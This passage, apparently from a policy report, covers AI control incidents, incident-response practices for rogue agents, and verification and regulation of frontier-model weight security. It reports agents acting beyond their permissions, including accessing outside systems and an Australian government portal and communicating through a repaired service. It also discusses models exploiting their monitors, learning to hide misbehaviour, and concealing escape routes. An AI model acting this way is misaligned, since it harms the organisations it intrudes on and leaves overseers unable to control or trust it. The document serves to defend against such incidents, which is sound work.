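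An action counts as instructed if either the operator or an attacker directed it. If a stranger's letter tricks the mail assistant into sending out a confidential file, the ministry has had a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the model was following the attacker's instructions. The agencies treat a deliberate backdoor in the same way. They define a control incident as one that starts with an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by the computers or data it puts at risk, so a single event can be both, as the Hugging Face intrusion was.

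Distinguishing a prompt injection from a control incident helps responders find the cause. After a prompt injection, the ministry should look at what the model read and what it had permission to do. After a control incident, the developer also has to work out what in the model's training or task led it to act that way. In the first few hours, responders may not know which kind of incident it is, but they should stop the agent either way.

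In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. According to the article, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October, and about half of these reached an outside party. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the victims was doing either when it was hit. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair. Although the agencies want developers to warn outsiders and accept reports from them, the guidance gives a hospital that an agent has broken into little advice on what to do next.

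### The ten practices

National Law Review summarises all ten practices, which follow an incident from preparation to reporting.

| Stage | Practices | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access they need, limit contact between them, build a quick way to stop them, run drills and assess the risk before starting |
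| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and securing the monitors | Watch the agents' reasoning and outputs as well as the computers and network, set traps for escaped agents and keep logs out of their reach |
| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Save the records, stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel any credentials they obtained |
| Recover | 7. Checks before a restart | Rebuild from trusted copies, repair the flaws and test the controls |
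| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Warn everyone whose systems the agents used, meet legal duties to report and share the lessons |

The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses, including weaknesses in the monitoring. Developers should therefore treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that checks it. Detection may be the hardest stage. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

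Recovery needs extra care when a model is still in training. If a developer penalises the model only when a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to hide the behaviour. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

The agencies want developers to show, before a restart, that their new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. This recovery practice could have helped OpenAI in early July. A fix got the service running again, but within four days the agents were communicating through it.

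NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response. It is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### The first day after an agent leaves its bounds

In this example, a government laboratory is testing 300 agents on an isolated network. At 7 p.m. a monitor reports that one has contacted an outside server. The times in this plan are illustrative, but most of the steps come from the agencies' guidance.

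| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 p.m. | Automatic controls | Stop the agent, pause the other 299 and block all outgoing connections |
| 7:15 p.m. | Duty officer | Confirms the shutdown and cancels every password and key the agents could have reached |
| 8:00 p.m. | Investigators | Save the evidence before anyone rebuilds a machine |
| 10:00 p.m. | Duty officer | Warns the server's owner and anyone else whose systems or passwords the agents used |
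| Midnight | Laboratory director | Informs the national cybersecurity agency, and the police if there may have been a crime |
| 7:00 a.m. | Investigators | Search earlier tests for similar behaviour |
| 7:00 p.m. | Laboratory director | Reviews a first written account and keeps the agents off |

The duty officer must be able to stop everything without asking permission. If the officer had to wait until the director arrived at 8 a.m., the agents would have 13 hours, the same time OpenAI's agents took to do much of their work at Hugging Face. Even 15 minutes may be too long, so software should act first. Isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through other services it has access to, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes. The officer also has to cancel passwords.

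If the laboratory stops all 300 agents, it loses little more than a night of testing. The same policy could be disastrous at a benefits agency whose agents process payments. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend much more than necessary. The agency should decide in advance which agents it can stop separately and which work its staff could do by hand.

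Investigators need the model's weights, the test environment, the network logs and a timestamped record of everything the agents wrote, did or tried to do. Even rejected actions may show what an agent was aiming for. Running the test again can't replace this evidence, because a model may behave differently the second time. If the laboratory uses AI to read thousands of pages of logs, the agencies recommend including a model from a different family and having people verify the key facts.

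A laboratory should tell outsiders about an incident before it can fully explain what happened. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on June 18, but Services Australia, the agency affected, did not learn of it until September 10. During those 84 days, Services Australia could not check what else the agent had done. US developers can voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA.

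The laboratory should not restart the agents until it has shown that:

- it has rebuilt the affected systems from copies made before the incident;
- it has repaired the flaws the agents used, or reported them to whoever can;
- the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work;
- the new controls stop a replay of the incident;
- people and other AI systems have tried to find a different way out.

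A successful replay shows only that the agents could not escape by the same route, so the laboratory also needs the last of these tests. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want agents to resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Restarting the agents should therefore require the director's personal approval, even though the duty officer can stop them alone, and the director should record which risks remain.

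## Checking the protection and deciding who can require it

A laboratory that wants to restart its agents has to show that its new controls work. Similarly, when a developer claims to have reached a security level, a government needs evidence that the claim is true, and somebody needs the power to act if it isn't.

### What each kind of check can show

| Check | What the examiners do | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
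|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Read policies, logs and staff records | The developer has suitable rules and keeps records of following them | Rules that people ignore, and flaws that nobody has recorded |
| Inspection | Visit the site, interview staff and compare the equipment with the plans | The measures were in place on the day | Hidden flaws, and habits that return when the inspectors leave |
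| Attack by a human team | Try to break in as a real attacker would | That team did not get in with the time and methods it had | Attackers with more time, other skills or earlier access |
| Attack by AI | Run one or more models against the system many times | Those models did not get in with those tools and that budget | Bribery, burglary and newer models |
| Formal proof | Prove mathematically that a component's design meets its specification | No input can make that design break the specification | Dangers outside the specification, faulty manufacture and the rest of the system |

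Suppose a developer requires two people to approve any copying of its weights. An auditor finds the rule in the staff handbook and a year of forms with two signatures each, and gives the developer a clean result. But an inspector who visits the site discovers that one custodian signs a stack of blank forms for colleagues on the night shift. An attacking team avoids the rule entirely by finding an unlisted copy of the weights on an old backup server.

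A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no attack test can do. If engineers prove that the limiter at the edge of a weight enclave never lets out more than 1 megabyte a second, that result holds even for input from an attacker cleverer than any available tester. But the proof doesn't cover data that bypasses the limiter, for example through a second cable installed by a technician. A government should ask for proofs of the few simple parts that everything else depends on, and use attack tests to look for ways around them.

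Automated checks can fail too. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security, describes independent tests of the scanners that companies use to show they meet the payment card industry's rules. Some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

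### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness. A failed attack is harder to interpret, even if testers repeat it many times.

Suppose testers attack a weight enclave 20 times and fail every time. If each attempt is independent and has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 13.9 percent (0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the testers can rule out only success rates above that. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 78 percent chance of getting in at least once.

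To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the testers would have to fail 299 times in a row. Human teams can't realistically run that many tests. Mitch and colleagues describe an exercise in which a CISA team spent eight months attacking a single federal agency. Twenty such exercises, one after another, would take more than 13 years. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, while an OC5 operation can last for years.

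The attempts also have to be independent, but they rarely are. A team that fails 20 times may have missed the same weakness each time.

The calculation also applies only to attackers like the testers. If a team of skilled people spends two months trying to break into a network and fails, that is some evidence that similar teams would fail too. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker whose AI can search every program on the network for new flaws at once, or about a foreign service that already employs one of the network's technicians.

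AISI's results on the Zero Energy network show how large the error can be. A tester with only GPT-5.6 Sol could have seen it fail 20 times and reported a success rate below 14 percent, but GPT-6.2 Astra got in every time.

AI attackers make large numbers of trials affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price 299 attempts would cost about $50,000. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company already tests its own containment with teams of its strongest models, which continuously try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

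This is a useful test, but the system may next have to contain a stronger model than the ones that tested it. A misaligned model might also find a way out and not report it. Also testing with another developer's model would reduce this risk. Testers can also plant flaws of known difficulty and count how many the attacker reports, whether it is a model or a human team. If the attacker misses half, its failure to find anything else is weak evidence that the system is secure.

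### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health security

Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of US security rules, including those for nuclear power plants, chemical plants and health records, and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that a system of security rules needs four elements: leadership with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and a way to enforce them. Where one of these elements was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

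Enforcing security standards takes both legal authority and enough staff. For years, an electricity industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation ran voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. US health privacy rules are already enforceable and cover more than a million organisations, but at one point the government had only 60 investigators to enforce them, or more than 16,000 organisations per investigator.

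Requirements can be precise or flexible. Precise rules are easy to check but may not suit every site. For example, a rule that demands a fence makes little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals, where locks would work better than a fence around half the campus. A flexible rule states the result and lets the organisation choose the method, as the 18 standards for chemical plants did. But somebody has to judge whether the method is good enough, which takes skilled inspectors and leaves more room for argument.

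Requirements can also go out of date or lapse. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its power to enforce the chemical rules expired in 2023.

The evidence on verification is probably the most relevant to AI. The Pentagon used to let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of these contractors and found that some did not consistently use basic measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. The Pentagon now requires independent assessments for many contractors. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began to audit organisations that had assessed themselves. AI developers may be more skilled than the average contractor or clinic, but they have the same reason to judge themselves leniently.

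Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke a plant's licence, and the health department publishes a list of breaches that affect more than 500 people, but across the seven systems a company that fails a check usually gets a chance to correct the problem first. This approach works better for a missing document than for a stolen model, because correcting the problem does not bring the weights back.

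Mitch and colleagues could not determine which system produced the best security because too little data is public. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. The comparison suggests that AI regulators would have one advantage. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect all of them closely, which the health department could not do with a million organisations.

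### Present arrangements in the United States and Europe

The main US measure is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

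Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. This is all voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order deals mainly with what a model could do to other people's computers. It protects the developer's secrets while the government has access to the model. It does not require the developer to guard the weights to any particular standard, so a company could complete the 30-day review with security that a criminal gang could defeat.

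In August the White House agreed the details of its framework with leading AI companies but decided not to publish them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework appears to cover only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the White House briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art abilities" nor "a risk to national security" had a clear definition.

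The framework reportedly asks companies to submit models when they are almost ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access records, and the developer's staff have limited use of them. If the reports are right, the strictest protection starts late. A thief could have copied the weights at any time since training, and the company might have been using the model internally for months.

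Semafor's *View* defends some of the secrecy. Early access gives the government a head start on new attack and defence methods, which it would want to keep private anyway, and nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. But the column concedes that a secret process doesn't inspire confidence, and that governments don't approve medicines or test cars in secret.

As a compromise, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that officials could publish the thresholds that trigger a review of an AI system but keep the tests classified. A developer would then know when to expect a review without learning how to pass it. In export control, the government has long published thresholds, such as the strength of an encryption method, while keeping its own tests classified.

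The published part of the system is voluntary, but the government has shown it can use other powers. De Mooy notes that in the two months after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Companies may therefore see cooperation as less optional than the order suggests, and they have no published standard for how much is enough.

Agencies have since also issued advice, including the September warning about distillation and the October practices for AI incidents, but neither sets a binding standard for protecting weights.

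On September 29 the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor their models and stop them from hacking other systems, and to have an internal team make sure the controls work. The Accord also provides for outside audits and oversight by company boards. But an audit of how well a company controls its model's behavior would not necessarily test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

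Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The vice president also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The promises may still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign.

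| Element | What the United States has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Agencies with the necessary expertise, and an NSA director who decides which models to review | Power under the June order to make a developer protect its weights |
| Requirements | Voluntary commitments, RAND's controls for SL3 and a partial draft for SL5 | A binding level of protection for each kind of model |
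| Verification | Voluntary review of new models, and outside audits under the Accord | Regular independent attacks on the developers' own defences |
| Enforcement | Public pressure, government contracts and export controls | A set penalty for weak security |

Of RAND's four elements, the US arrangements are strongest on expertise and weakest on enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely entirely on faith in institutions when verifiable evidence is possible.

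Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, although legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July 2026. Some proposals in Congress would fill part of the gap. De Mooy describes one, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would introduce independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

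The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment they run on. Developers can show that they comply in several ways, including by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, each developer is expected to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it expects. This makes claims easier to check, but each developer still judges whether to expect a top-priority state operation.

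METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for such a policy, based mainly on the code's chapter on safety and security and written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. It can help a company write its own policy, but an auditor would still have to check whether the company follows it.

### Four ways to assign responsibility

#### Developers in charge

Developers know their own systems best and can change a control within days, without waiting for a new regulation. They sometimes accept setbacks for safety, as when OpenAI paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

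The main objection is that the company deciding how much security it needs also pays for it. A developer that spends heavily on protection can fall behind a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's reviews may go to an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, but neither is an outside regulator. Developers could instead set up a joint body to certify one another. Mitch and colleagues expect its standards to be fairly weak, because companies could refuse to join if the requirements were too strict.

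#### Partnership with security agencies

A government can help willing companies without passing a law. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June memorandum on security partnerships also tells agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Agencies can offer help that only a state can supply, and they can test a company's defences by attacking them with methods they have seen foreign services use. Such tests would be much more realistic than most private ones.

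Such help reaches only the companies that ask for it, and its quality varies. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shared too many technical details that companies could find for themselves and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend.

Partnership can also be unfair to companies outside the group and hard for the public to scrutinise. Nolan reports that smaller developers worry customers will prefer "government-approved" models. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put AI oversight in a civilian-led system, told her that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A spy agency also has mixed motives as a tester, since it may want to keep a useful flaw secret for its own operations.

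#### Binding standards

Of the options Mitch and colleagues compared, legally enforced standards offered the most security. They would apply to every developer of high-risk models, so a careful company would have less reason to fear domestic rivals with weaker security. In an illustrative version, models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would face the strictest rules, including government attack tests. Developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours.

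Even this version would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. A law would have to go further if it were meant to defend against a top-priority state operation targeting a model that could automate AI research.

The main objections are the cost and the effect on research. A company might need months to comply, while a foreign competitor faced no such rules. Small companies would suffer most if the same rules applied to everyone, which is why the proposal sorts models by the computing power used to train them. But this is a crude measure of danger, because a model distilled from a stronger one might need far less computing power and fall below the threshold while still being very capable.

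Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. In the illustrative version, fines for critical violations start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million limit after 78 days. If better security cost $2 billion, as in the earlier invented example about choosing a security level, paying the fine would be cheaper. The power to suspend training or release would probably be a stronger incentive.

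At least one leading developer, Anthropic, supports binding rules. In June, it proposed outside evaluations and penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The proposal fits Anthropic's position that it can't commit alone to the highest protection.

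A government could start with its own contracts, which need no new law. Mitch and colleagues point to a gap it should close first. Federal agencies can use frontier models through approved cloud services, but developers don't have to apply all the same controls to the systems where they build those models. An agency could therefore buy a model from a secure cloud after someone had tampered with it or stolen it during development. The contract should cover the systems where the developer trains the model as well as those where the agency uses it.

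#### A government-run project

A state that owned the project could impose the strictest vetting and isolation, and accept delays that would ruin a business, because it would not have to weigh security against product launches. This is the best argument for a government project, particularly if the model would attract a rival state's strongest attack.

But governments have a poor record of keeping secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of records on about 21.5 million people, including background checks for security clearances. In 2016 and 2017, an unknown group published hacking tools widely believed to have come from the NSA. A government project would also put much of the most valuable research in one place, so one successful spy might get nearly all of it.

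A government that controlled the only AGI, and could classify nearly everything about it, would have enormous power and face few outside checks. Secrecy would prevent most independent researchers from finding flaws, and many of the best engineers might refuse to work under such restrictions. Private developers concentrate power too, but courts, competitors and regulators can limit what they do.

### Which option a government should choose

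A government doesn't need to take over the development of most models. Binding standards for the few companies at the frontier, with regular attack tests by government teams, would address the clearest weakness in the present US system. In the meantime, partnerships can supply intelligence and vetting, and contracts can introduce the first requirements. The government should hire and train inspectors before the rules take effect, because a strict law with too few inspectors would mostly produce paperwork.

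The argument for government ownership is stronger for a small facility that runs only the most dangerous models, because it would be easier to isolate and would leave most research elsewhere. Someone outside the agency that runs it would still have to test its security. In the cases Mitch and colleagues studied, many of the failures were exposed by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A secret AI facility would need similar auditors, with the clearances to enter it, the skill to attack it and the right to report their findings to the legislature.
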